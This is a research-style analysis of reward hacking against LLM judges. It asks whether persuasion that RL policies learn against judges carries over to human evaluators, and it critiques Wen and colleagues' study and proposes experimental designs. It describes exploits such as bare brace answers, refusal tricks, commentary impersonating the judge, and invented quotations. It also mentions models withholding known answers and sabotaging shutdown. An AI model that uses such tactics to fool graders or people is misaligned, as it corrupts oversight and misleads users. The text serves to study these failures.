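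The exposure formula doesn't depend on whether a person would be convinced, which fits the view that human readers have no influence on training. But absurd exploits won't necessarily come first, because an ordinary policy writes plausible mistakes all the time and hardly ever writes a lone brace. Suppose half of its 256 answers in a step are fluent but wrong, and a judge without an answer key accepts 40% of those. That makes about 51 rewarded errors per step, compared with 3.2 for the empty claim of proof. GRPO would reinforce this style of error as long as the judge's average acceptance rate was below 40%.

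Lyu and colleagues could not have observed this. Their judges could compare each response with the correct answer, so they accepted few ordinary mistakes, and the detectors ignored any response that contained real mathematical work. The study explains which crude exploit a policy finds first, but not whether crude exploits come before persuasive ones.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence on that question. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature. They tested four features (particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise) on each of two sets of tasks, for eight runs in total. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

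The policy tended to find the bonus sooner when good answers already had the feature it rewarded. In the instruction-following task, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in successful answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, also concludes that exploitation depends on how easily a policy can discover a flaw. Six runs with artificial bonuses are weak evidence, and no people rated the outputs. Still, the runs suggest that training may find features common in good answers, which readers are more likely to trust, before it finds obviously strange ones.

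### What happens after a patch

Supporters of the transfer view can reply that crude exploits don't last. A developer who sees a policy answering every question with a brace will patch the judge, perhaps with a rule that rejects such answers, or make it harder to fool by using several judges or a debate. The policy then has to find another exploit. Developers patch what they notice, so the exploits that survive are the ones people missed. After enough rounds, this could select for answers that fool people, even though the reward never includes a human verdict.

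Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, saw something similar when they trained models to score well under simulated regulations. Whenever a model found a loophole, they added a rule that closed it, and strategies that broke the rule earned nothing. The process never stabilized, and the models moved to subtler loopholes that were harder to detect. But regulations are only a distant analogy for graded answers. The model could also read each new rule, while a policy trained against a patched judge receives only the changed reward.

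Two of the studies of judges include small-scale patching, and neither shows a shift towards persuasion. Liu and colleagues noticed adversarial outputs in preliminary runs, so they told the judges to give very low marks to answers crafted to win a high score, and marked where each answer began and ended. The refusal trick emerged despite these patches. It was more elaborate than a bare claim of correctness, but a person would probably still reject it. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to target the trick, and gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

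Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally settled on. The policy then exploited a different pattern, and the block delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The new pattern was also crude, as expected, since the policy had been seeded with 14 crude patterns.

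Using a stronger judge is a more general way to patch exploits. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a panel of stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited rubric criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. This judge still gave credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, implied a point without stating it, or merely dealt with the right topic. A busy human grader could easily make the same mistakes. Careful graders might avoid them, since each model on the panel that caught them agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

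However, these errors don't show that exploits become subtler, because the stronger judge in this setting reduced the number of exploits without changing their kind. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

### Testing the reply by patching in rounds

Researchers could test the effect of repeated patching by measuring how often people approve wrong answers after each patch. They would need questions with hidden ground truth, a policy and an unpatched judge. In each round, they would train the policy until the judge accepted a fixed share of its wrong answers, say 80%, and then show a sample of those answers to people. They would then patch the judge to reject the most common exploit, check that it still accepted correct answers, and restart training from the original policy,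 because training accumulated over several rounds could itself make the answers more persuasive.

The table gives invented results for three patches. As in the earlier example, people accept 40% of wrong answers from both the untrained policy and a ground-truth control.

| Patches to the judge | Human false approval if exploits stay crude | Human false approval if exploits become persuasive |
|---|---|---|
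| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 8% | 25% |
| Two | 4% | 45% |
| Three | 7% | 60% |

Crude exploits push the human rate below its starting point, because people spot a brace more easily than an ordinary mistake. The rise from 5% to 25% in the last column means only that the exploits have become less absurd, since people still accept fewer wrong answers than they do from the control. Transfer appears after the second patch, when the rate passes 40%. A researcher who compared each round only with the one before would mistake the earlier rise for transfer.

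A third possible outcome is that the patches work and the judge's false approval rate no longer reaches 80%. To recognize this, researchers would have to set a maximum number of steps in advance. Lyu and colleagues' 300-step runs took about five hours each on a single graphics processor, so running many rounds of that length would be practical. But the refusal trick in Liu and colleagues' study increased sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a judge that looks secure at step 300 could still be exploited later.

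Each round also needs new evaluators, since people who have seen an exploit will recognize it again. The rates should cover only questions that the policy gets wrong in every round, a restriction like the one Wen and colleagues used. Otherwise a policy that answers everything with a brace would add many easy questions to the count, and people would reject any wrong answer to those.

The experiment could also test the claim that patching selects for exploits that people miss. In one arm, developers would read a sample of outputs without the answer key and patch whatever looked wrong, as they do in practice. In the other, they would use the key to list every wrong answer that the judge had accepted, and patch the most common pattern whether or not it looked suspicious. If human false approval rose above the control's only in the first arm, the likely cause would be the developers' blind spots.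 A rise in both arms would suggest that the policy learns to persuade once the easy exploits are gone, however developers choose their patches.

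## The view that faulty training setups produce the effect

A policy learns to persuade its judge when persuasion earns more reward than answering correctly. If answering correctly is easier in a sound training setup, the danger to readers is smaller than the published results suggest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original experiment by Wen and colleagues made it almost impossible for the policy to answer correctly.

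Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the incentive is in standard practice, where developers train on annotators' ratings. Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of ordinary methods, in contrast to studies that induce misleading behaviour on purpose, for example with rewards designed to be hacked. Chandna and colleagues think the setup was so easy to hack that the result is closer to those studies.

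### Missing text and truncated prompts

In the reading task, the stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code gave the policy only about the first 482. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, which is too few for an average story but 8.5 times what it received. To estimate the effect, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o rated the shortened version insufficient for about 86 to 88% of questions. It answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly from the full story, so it could do the task. But the prompt asked whether the shortened text settled the answer "unambiguously", so some of the shortened stories rated insufficient may still have contained useful clues.

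A policy that got the other 12 to 14% of questions right and guessed the rest would be correct about 56 or 57% of the time. We should therefore expect this policy's accuracy to stay roughly flat, whatever else it learned. But accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for correct answers, which suggests that there was some room for improvement. They don't mention giving that policy more of the story, so the shortened versions probably contained clues that the policy didn't learn to use when it was trained on the judge's reward.

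The judge had even less information. It received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned to grade without the stories, so it could learn what accepted arguments tend to sound like but could not check quotations against the text.

Chandna and colleagues noticed the problem when they ran the original code and each trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, some choosing A and others B. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B in 88.5% of cases, which they hadn't known. A policy stuck on one letter can raise its reward only by arguing better for that letter, so it isn't hiding a right answer it has found. Its arguments can still mislead readers, and the false approval rate counts their mistakes whether or not the policy could have found the right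 answer.

The programming run had milder faults. The code limited each prompt to 384 tokens, which cut off part of the problem in roughly 30% of cases according to the detailed check (about 35% according to the summary). The policy's programs also had to fit within 384 tokens, and some of the dataset's sample solutions are longer than that. Chandna and colleagues suggest the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programmers.

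The ground-truth control supports their caution. Wen and colleagues describe no training difference except the reward, so the control probably had the same limits, yet programmers' false approval rate rose much less for its programs. The limits alone therefore can't explain the result, although they may have made the flawed reward more harmful. Researchers could check this without new training by splitting the existing human verdicts by whether the problem fit in the prompt. If false approval rose only for truncated problems, truncation would be the likely cause. A similar rise for complete problems would rule out truncation, but not the limit on program length.

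### The rerun with the full story

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the published training pattern for the reading task with the general reward model. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes at once:

- They gave both the policy and the judge the full story.
- They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens.
- They rewrote the prompts. The policy now had to reason before choosing an answer, where previously it had chosen first and then justified its choice. The judge's new prompt closely followed one from an earlier study of debate.

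This time, reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The policy also chose the two letters about equally often. (The training curve gives a lower starting point, 36%, and ends at 70%. It also dips early on, when the policy sometimes ran out of tokens before stating its choice.)

The rerun shows that a policy trained against a model judge can become much more accurate. It doesn't show that people would find the remaining errors easier to spot, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. At 72% accuracy, 28 answers in 100 are still wrong, compared with 51 before training. If readers accepted 40% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, the number they accepted per 100 answers would fall from about 20 to 18, even though the wrong answers had become much more persuasive.

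Chandna and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing, as Wen and colleagues did, that a policy must hack the reward model before it can fool people. That is a reasonable assumption about the policy as a whole, but rising accuracy doesn't mean the judge has stopped accepting errors. A policy can learn to answer easy questions correctly and to argue more persuasively when it gets hard ones wrong, and both would raise its reward. The judge's false approval rate would show whether this happened, but the results reported for the rerun include only reward and accuracy.

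### What the ablation leaves unclear

Because the rerun changed three things, Chandna and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the story with an ablation, a run that removes one component to measure its contribution. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but shortened the policy's stories again and gave the judge no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The gain in accuracy therefore depended on the full story, although the comparison can't show whether access to it mattered more for the policy or the judge.

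The result for reward hacking is much harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking was already absent in the ablation, even though both models lacked the story. The older model or the old prompts must therefore have contributed to the original pattern. This conflicts with their summary, in which they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. They didn't test the model and the prompts separately, partly because each run with full stories needed eight A100 graphics processors for about three days. They argue that the result is fragile either way, since it depends either on one old model or on prompts that a small step towards realism would change.

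Another possible explanation is that the new judge was better informed than the original one. According to one of the new prompts, an automatic check has compared the policy's quotations with the story and marked each one as verified or unverified, and the judge shouldn't trust the unverified ones. These marks give the judge some information about the story even if it has never read it. Invented quotations were among the tactics that had misled readers in the original study. If the check remained in place during the ablation, as the description suggests, the policy had less to gain from inventing evidence.

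The answer also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues require accuracy to fall while the reward rises, whereas Wen and colleagues require only that the reward improves significantly and accuracy doesn't. Chandna and colleagues note that their reward curves show only that the reward increased during training. If it increased in the ablation too, a policy with near-chance accuracy was earning more reward without giving better answers, which is reward hacking by Wen and colleagues' definition. Its arguments may have become more persuasive, but only a test with human readers could show whether they did.

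In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, ask researchers who study human-like misbehaviour in models to test how much their results depend on design choices and to rule out simpler explanations. One of their examples is a study in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also rescored the same model outputs with different judges and cut-offs, and the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

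Human verdicts support Wen and colleagues' claim that people approved more wrong answers. Their claim that standard training causes this still needs a comparison that varies only the training setup. Chandna and colleagues varied the setup, but they changed several parts of it at once and did not collect human verdicts.

### The original authors' reply

The version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 ends with a reply from the original authors. They say they deliberately limited the judge's information to simulate a person who doesn't have time to check a long article. They argue that this doesn't make the misleading answers intentional, because they never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. A reward that can be hacked, they say, is not in itself an instruction to mislead people. They also say that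 truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford the long inputs that leading laboratories use.

Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions the missing stories or the truncation, which suggests to them that these were bugs. An appendix lists the inputs for each stage of training and includes no story among the judge's inputs. But it includes none among the policy's inputs either, although the policy did receive part of one, so a reader couldn't have worked out from the appendix that the judge was missing the story.

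The two sides also disagree about precedent. The original authors cite earlier experiments in which judges evaluated arguments about stories they couldn't read in full. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine and, in some conditions, a second debater arguing for the other answer. Without such help, a judge can only go by how convincing the argument sounds. On the cost of long inputs, Llama 3.1 had already been out for a couple of months when the paper appeared.

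The critics have the stronger argument about realism in the reading task. The human evaluators had three minutes, which is too short to study 5,000 tokens but long enough to look up a quotation or skim the relevant scene. The judge could do neither, so it simulated them poorly. Truncation may well be common, but a team that noticed its policy answering B almost every time would probably look for the cause before releasing the model.

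The original paper is more convincing when it distinguishes a flawed reward from an intention to deceive. Developers can give a judge too little information without intending any harm. A judge that reads an agent's final report may have no record of what the agent did, and a judge grading a summary may not have the whole document. If missing information makes policies more misleading, developers need to know that, even if the information was missing here because of a bug.

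### What the critique does to the human results

The faults limit what we can learn from the experiment about ordinary training, but the human verdicts are still useful. People who had the story accepted many more wrong answers after the policy had trained against a judge that didn't have it. This is evidence that persuasion learned on a poorly informed judge can work on better-informed people, as the transfer view predicts. It counts against the view that exploits work only on the judge they were learned on, at least for reward models fitted to human ratings.

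The critique mainly concerns how often a judge's false approval rate would rise in the first place. If a developer gives the policy and the judge the right material, the rate might never rise much, and there would be little persuasion to transfer to people. If the rate rose anyway, nothing in the rerun suggests that people would be safe.

The evidence for that earlier step is also narrow. Chandna and colleagues retrained the policy in only one of the three settings. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem because it learned to grade without the stories, but they didn't test this. For programming, they checked the lengths of prompts and solutions and measured the starting policy's accuracy, but did no new training. The programming judge was also limited in a different way, since it ran each program on two real tests, which gave it some information about correctness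 but not enough.

In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, buyers had fewer regrets when the chatbot's judge was given simulated outcomes. This is separate evidence that a judge's missing information can cause harm. The study varied only the judge's information, so it can't show what happens when the policy also lacks information.

### Separating the policy's information from the judge's

A cleaner experiment would train four policies from the same starting model. Two would receive the full story and two only its first 482 tokens. Within each pair, one policy would train against a judge with the full story and the other against a judge with no story. All four would use the same prompts and number of training steps. People would then evaluate wrong answers from all four policies, with access to the full story and the same time limit.

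Each view makes different predictions about people's false approval rate, measured against a ground-truth control.

| Policy receives | Judge receives | If persuasion carries over to people | If exploits stay with the judge | If missing information is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full story | Full story | Rise, provided the judge also accepts more errors | No rise | Little or no rise |
| Full story | No story | Rise | No rise | Clear rise |
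| Opening only | Full story | Rise, provided the judge also accepts more errors | No rise | Small rise |
| Opening only | No story | Rise | No rise | Largest rise |

The row where the judge and the people both have the full story matters most, because it is the only one where the transfer view and the missing-information view clearly disagree. If both the judge and people accept more wrong answers there, faulty setups can't be the whole explanation. If only the judge accepts more, the exploits work only on the judge. If the judge's rate doesn't rise, the missing-information view's prediction holds, but the experiment can't show whether persuasion would have transferred to people, because training didn't make wrong answers more persuasive to the judge. A judge with the full story may also be too weak to use it, which is a problem of capability rather than information.

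The middle rows show which model's lack of information matters more. The missing-information view predicts more harm when only the judge lacks the story than when only the policy does. A policy with the full story can argue for the right answer using real evidence, but a judge without the story can't reliably tell that evidence from a convincing invention. If instead the policy has only the opening, it often has to guess, but a judge with the story can reject many of its bad guesses and invented quotations.

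For example, suppose transfer is 3 percentage points when both the judge and the policy have the full story, 15 when only the judge lacks it, 6 when only the policy lacks it, and 22 when both lack it. Withholding the full story from the judge then adds 12 points if the policy has the full story and 16 if the policy has only the opening. Withholding it from the policy adds only 3 or 7 points. A developer with these results should fix the judge's inputs first. The missing information would explain most of the effect in the original setup, but the remaining 3 points would be too small to interpret without a large sample.

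Four details of the design could spoil the comparison:

- **Quotation marks from the automatic check.** Researchers should switch the check off in all four runs, because it gives information about the story to a judge that is supposed to have none. They could add it later as a separate condition.
- **Different questions.** As in the original study, the main comparison should use only questions that all the policies get wrong.
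- **A fixed letter.** Each policy should answer every question twice, with the options in opposite orders. A policy that always chooses B will then be wrong exactly once per question, which makes it easier to find shared errors. The check also reveals the problem before anyone pays for human evaluations.
- **The controls.** Each amount of story needs its own ground-truth control, because a policy that has read only the opening will probably argue differently even if its reward is accurate.

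At the speed of the rerun, four policies and two controls would take at most about 18 days on eight A100 processors. With 200 wrong answers per policy and one human verdict on each, the margin of error on a difference between two policies would be about 10 points. That is precise enough to detect a rise as large as the one in the original reading task, but not to show that a policy with full information causes no transfer. About 800 answers per policy would reduce the margin to 5 points, so researchers with a limited budget should spend most of it on comparing the policy trained with both full stories to its control.

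## A core experiment with human panels

No published study appears to have trained a policy by reinforcement learning against a prompted general-purpose model and then reported how often people approve the policy's wrong answers. Several studies come close. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, but their training rewards came from fitted reward models and a script. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, and Kenton and colleagues trained policies against prompted judges but reported no human verdicts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts and used other models to recheck the answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, asked people to check solutions written to convince a smaller model, but that model was trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect.

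The missing experiment has six steps:

1. Choose questions with known answers, and hide the answers from the judge and the human evaluators.
2. Train a policy against the judge, train comparison policies from the same starting model with other rewards, and save checkpoints (copies of each policy) along the way.
3. Confirm on new questions that the judge accepts more of the judge-trained policy's wrong answers than it did before training.
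4. Sample answers to the same new questions from every policy.
5. Show the answers to people without telling them which policy wrote which.
6. Compare people's false approval rates on questions that all the policies got wrong.

### Choosing the questions

The questions have to be hard enough to mislead people. Wang used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. One of them, a model with 7 billion parameters, accepted a neat solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Most adults would catch that within three minutes. If people reject almost every wrong answer, the experiment can't detect a difference between the policies. A pilot study should therefore identify questions on which people accept perhaps 30 to 50% of the untrained policy's wrong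 answers.

The policy also has to make enough errors. Zhou calculates how far a judge's approval rate exceeds the policy's accuracy:

excess = (1 − accuracy) × false approval rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The formula implies that the excess can't exceed the policy's error rate. A policy that is right 90% of the time leaves little room for reward hacking and produces few wrong answers to show people. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Zhou's starting model was right 89% of the time, and training led to no hacking.

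On GSM8K, Zhou kept accuracy near 20% by making the models answer in a format that suppressed their reasoning. The judge's false approval rate then rose from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed flat. The handicap makes hacking easy to observe, but sceptics could object, as they did to Wen and colleagues, that the policy had little chance of answering correctly. Naturally difficult questions avoid this problem. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about 67% of their competition problems, and their policy started slightly below that.

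Before training, researchers should log the exact text that each model receives. In a programming experiment, Zhou automatically checked that no judge prompt revealed the results of the tests that decided correctness. The log would also show whether the policy and the judge get the whole problem. Chandna and colleagues noticed the missing text in Wen and colleagues' experiment only after people had evaluated the answers, when fixing it would have meant paying for a new human study.

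### Training until the judge accepts more errors

If the judge's false approval rate doesn't rise, there is nothing to transfer. Wang measures this rise with the fooled fraction, which is the increase in the false approval rate divided by the largest possible increase. This is useful because judges start with different error rates. For example, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy rose from 22% to 54%, or 32 points out of a possible 78, so the fooled fraction was 0.41. Before training, Wang fixed each judge's cut-off at a level that accepted 80% of correct answers, so that later changes in the rate would reflect changes in the policy's answers and not in the judge's standard.

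A reasonable requirement is a fooled fraction of at least 0.3 at two consecutive measurements. A judge that starts out accepting 20% of wrong answers would have to accept at least 44% to meet it. Wang's policies typically reached 0.3 between steps 13 and 49, depending on the judge and the policy, so researchers should save a checkpoint at least every ten steps early in training. They should use only the judge's verdicts to choose which checkpoint's answers to show people. Testing several checkpoints on people and reporting only the most persuasive would exaggerate the effect.

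Each reward needs more than one training run, because identical setups can produce different results. Zhou trained a Gemma model five times against its own verdicts. Its false approval rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. Across four of Wang's runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 in only one.

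Researchers should therefore train each policy at least three times, with different random seeds. They should also keep any judge-trained runs that didn't fool the judge as an extra comparison, since those policies had the same reward and the same amount of training as the ones that did. If people's false approval rate rises only for the runs that fooled the judge, the exploits are probably responsible. If it rises for all the judge-trained runs, training against a judge may make errors harder to see even without hacking.

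### Four policies to compare

| Policy | Reward in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Gives people's starting false approval rate |
| Judge-trained | The judge's score | Shows the rate after training against the judge |
| Ground-truth control | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one | Shows how much any similar training changes the rate |
| Adversarial | The judge's score if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right | Gives a rough upper bound on what this judge can teach |

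The ground-truth control shows whether the judge's reward caused a change. When Zhou trained a policy on the judge's verdicts, the judge's approval rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not improve. When Zhou used the same method to reward correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed.

Wang's control raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points after 150 steps, but produced no detectable gain in the smaller policy. A control that learns nothing is a weak comparison, because it may hardly differ from the starting model. Researchers should check that the control's accuracy has improved before they pay people to read its answers.

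The control can't replace the untrained policy, because rewarding correctness can also change how easy answers are to check. Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that people with limited time struggled to evaluate. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the control's arguments were often unconvincing.

Suppose people approve 40% of the untrained policy's errors, 30% of the control's and 40% of the judge-trained policy's. The judge-trained policy is no more persuasive than the untrained one. Its rate is 10 points above the control's only because the control became worse at arguing for wrong answers. If the rates were instead 40%, 50% and 52%, most of the rise would come from training in general, and only 2 points would be transfer. Reporting all three rates prevents either result from being misread.

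The adversarial policy helps interpret a result that shows little or no transfer. Kirchner and colleagues trained a similar "sneaky" model. It was rewarded more for any wrong solution than for any correct one, and most for wrong solutions that convinced the model checking them. As training went on, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky model's solutions.

Suppose people approve 40% of the control's errors and 42% of the judge-trained policy's. If they approve 65% of the adversarial policy's errors, the panel is clearly sensitive to persuasion learned from this judge, and ordinary training against the judge taught little of it. If they approve only 41%, the judge's weaknesses may differ from people's, or the panel may be too insensitive to persuasion. Including some wrong answers that fooled most people in the pilot would help tell these explanations apart, because a panel that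 rejects those too is probably behaving differently from the pilot group.

The upper bound is rough because it applies to one judge and one training method, and because the adversarial policy might settle on a crude exploit, such as answering with a single brace, before it learns to argue well. In that case, an ordinary judge-trained policy could be more persuasive than the adversarial one.

### Separating style from argument

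A higher false approval rate may come from better arguments for wrong answers or from a more confident, polished style. To separate these causes, researchers can have another model rewrite the untrained policy's wrong answers in the judge-trained policy's style while keeping every claim, calculation and final answer.

Suppose people approve 40% of the untrained policy's errors, 46% of the rewritten versions and 52% of the judge-trained policy's errors. Style would then account for about half of the 12-point rise. The other half would come from what the answers claim, such as subtler errors or false evidence that fits the question better.

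The rewriting model may change more than style, for example by correcting a mistake, dropping a weak step or adding polish of its own. Checkers who don't know the study's purpose should compare a sample of rewritten answers with the originals, and an automatic check should confirm that the final answers haven't changed. A second set of rewrites, which paraphrases the untrained policy's answers in their original style, would show how much rewriting itself affects approval. If people also approve 46% of these, the judge-trained policy's style explains none of the rise.

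Zhou has some evidence that style doesn't fully explain why model judges accept wrong answers. After training, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before. They were tidily structured but contained arithmetic errors. Length and decoration therefore don't explain the judge's mistakes, though the tidy structure may have helped.

Some policies also add text that doesn't belong in an ordinary answer. Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. People would probably find this suspicious, and they would soon learn to recognize the policy even without a label. The main comparison should leave the commentary in, because real readers would see it. A second version without it would show whether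 the mathematics itself is more convincing than before training. If people reject the full answers but accept the cleaned ones, the commentary protected them, and a developer could easily notice and remove it.

### When only the hard errors remain

The false approval rate can rise when training removes only the errors that are easy to spot. Suppose the untrained policy gives 100 wrong answers. Sixty contain errors that are easy to spot, and people approve 20% of these. The other 40 contain errors that are hard to spot, and people approve 70% of these. People therefore approve 12 answers from the first group and 28 from the second, for a false approval rate of 40%. If training removes all 60 easy errors and leaves the 40 hard ones, the rate rises to 70%.

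Training then teaches the policy to answer 40 of the easy questions correctly and changes nothing else. Of the 60 remaining wrong answers, 20 are easy and 40 are hard. People approve 4 of the easy ones and the same 28 hard ones, which is 32 out of 60, or 53%. The approval rate has risen by 13 points, even though each remaining wrong answer is as convincing as before.

Wen and colleagues' remedy was to compare only questions that every policy gets wrong, which leaves 60 questions in the example. People approved 32 of the answers to those questions from both the trained and the untrained policy, so the approval rate is 53% for each and the apparent effect disappears.

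This matters for the comparison with the control too, because the two rewards can lead to different accuracy. In Kenton and colleagues' study, accuracy peaked at about 73% with the judge's reward and 77% when the reward was correctness. This is less of a problem for the adversarial policy. If its training works, it will get nearly every question wrong, so it will hardly reduce the number of shared errors.

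Restricting the comparison has two drawbacks. It removes the questions on which training helped, so it can't measure overall approval or accuracy. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by adding 50 questions on which their two policies differed and weighting the results to represent the full set. Restricting the comparison can also confuse persuasion with ability. A policy that gets better at mathematics may still reach the wrong answer but make fewer mistakes along the way, so its errors become harder to find. The control should show the same improvement if better mathematics is the cause.

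Training against a strict judge can also lead a model to withhold answers it knows. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that policies trained against stricter judges, which didn't see the correct answers, gave fewer wrong answers but refused more often. With a Qwen policy and judge, the error rate fell from 31% to 2% as the judge became stricter. Under one strict setting, the policies withheld answers they knew for 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions.

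In the example, suppose the policy learns to answer no additional questions correctly but refuses 30 of the 40 hard ones. People then approve 12 of the 60 easy errors and 7 of the 10 hard ones, so the false approval rate falls from 40% to 27%, even though the remaining answers are no less persuasive. Researchers should count refusals separately, report their rate, and leave a question out of the main comparison if any policy refuses it.

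The way researchers sample answers can also change which questions a policy gets wrong. Training Wang's larger policy against a judge with 3 billion parameters raised its accuracy by 23 points when it chose words with some randomness. When it always chose the most probable next word, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could have been chance. Training had mostly made its random samples resemble the answer it already gave without randomness. Every policy should therefore use the same sampling method, preferably without randomness.

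The answer checker can favour a policy too. Wang's audit covered 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the automatic checker had marked wrong. The checker had misread 17 of them, and 12 of those came from one combination of judge and policy. Such uneven mistakes could create a difference between policies, so experimenters should check by hand every answer marked wrong before showing it to the panel.

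### When people approve more of everything

People may also become more lenient towards all of a policy's answers. Suppose they approve 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones before training, and 85% and 60% afterwards. The false approval rate has risen by 20 points, but people are about as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones as before.

The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") measures this ability. It assumes that evaluators form an impression of how convincing each answer is and approve those above some threshold. Correct answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The index is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the approval rates:

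d′ = z(approval rate for correct answers) − z(approval rate for wrong answers)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Before training, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.253), or 0.78. After training, it is 1.036 − 0.253, which is also 0.78. The evaluators' threshold has moved by about half a standard deviation, but their ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones hasn't changed. If they had approved 60% of wrong answers after training but still 70% of correct ones, d′ would have fallen to 0.27.

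Leniency still does harm because people approve more wrong answers. Suppose half of the policy's answers are wrong both before and after training. Before training, people approve 55 out of 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. After training, they approve 72 or 73, of which 30 are wrong, so the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 36% to 41%. They also approve seven or eight more correct answers. That gain might justify the extra errors in restaurant recommendations but not in drug doses.

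The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If people have only become more lenient, a warning might be enough. If evaluators in the example became stricter and went back to approving 70% of correct answers, they would also go back to approving about 40% of wrong ones. If d′ has fallen, a warning can reduce false approvals only by making people reject more correct answers than before. They would need better evidence or tools to tell correct answers from wrong ones as well as they once did.

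Cai and colleagues saw something like the lenient pattern in model judges, which accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, when explanations accompanied them. A policy that learned to exploit this tendency might also make people accept more answers of both kinds. If so, this would count as transfer as defined by the false approval rate, but d′ might not change.

Researchers have to calculate the index from questions that all the compared policies answered correctly and questions they all got wrong. Otherwise, changes in question difficulty could affect it. They can't calculate it for the adversarial policy, which should produce hardly any correct answers. Using the index also means assuming that evaluators' impressions of correct and wrong answers vary by the same amount. Researchers can check this by asking evaluators for confidence ratings.

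### Showing the answers to people

Each evaluator should see a random mixture of answers from all the policies, but never the same question twice. If each evaluator saw only one policy's answers, trust in that policy could build up over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people were significantly more likely to be persuaded by a model with a record of helpful advice than by one with a mixed record. Human persuaders gained no clear benefit from a good record.

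The ground-truth control will usually be right more often than the other policies. Evaluators who saw only its answers might learn to trust it and approve more of its errors, which would hide some of the transfer. Showing each evaluator a mix of unlabeled answers from the different policies prevents this. Evaluators should also receive no feedback on their verdicts until the end.

When evaluators see a mix of answers from different policies, an absurd answer from one policy could make them more suspicious of the next answer, even if it came from another policy. Researchers could test for this by showing a small, randomly chosen group answers from only one policy. Half of the answers each evaluator sees should be correct, since someone who notices that most answers are wrong may start rejecting everything.

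Researchers also have to decide whom to exclude. Wen and colleagues dropped readers who did badly in a trial phase, especially those who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. This improves the verdicts, but it removes the readers a persuasive policy is most likely to mislead. A better rule would exclude people only for cheating or failing simple attention checks, and use the same trial phase for everyone. Wen and colleagues also disabled copying in the programming task so that evaluators couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT, a precaution worth repeating.

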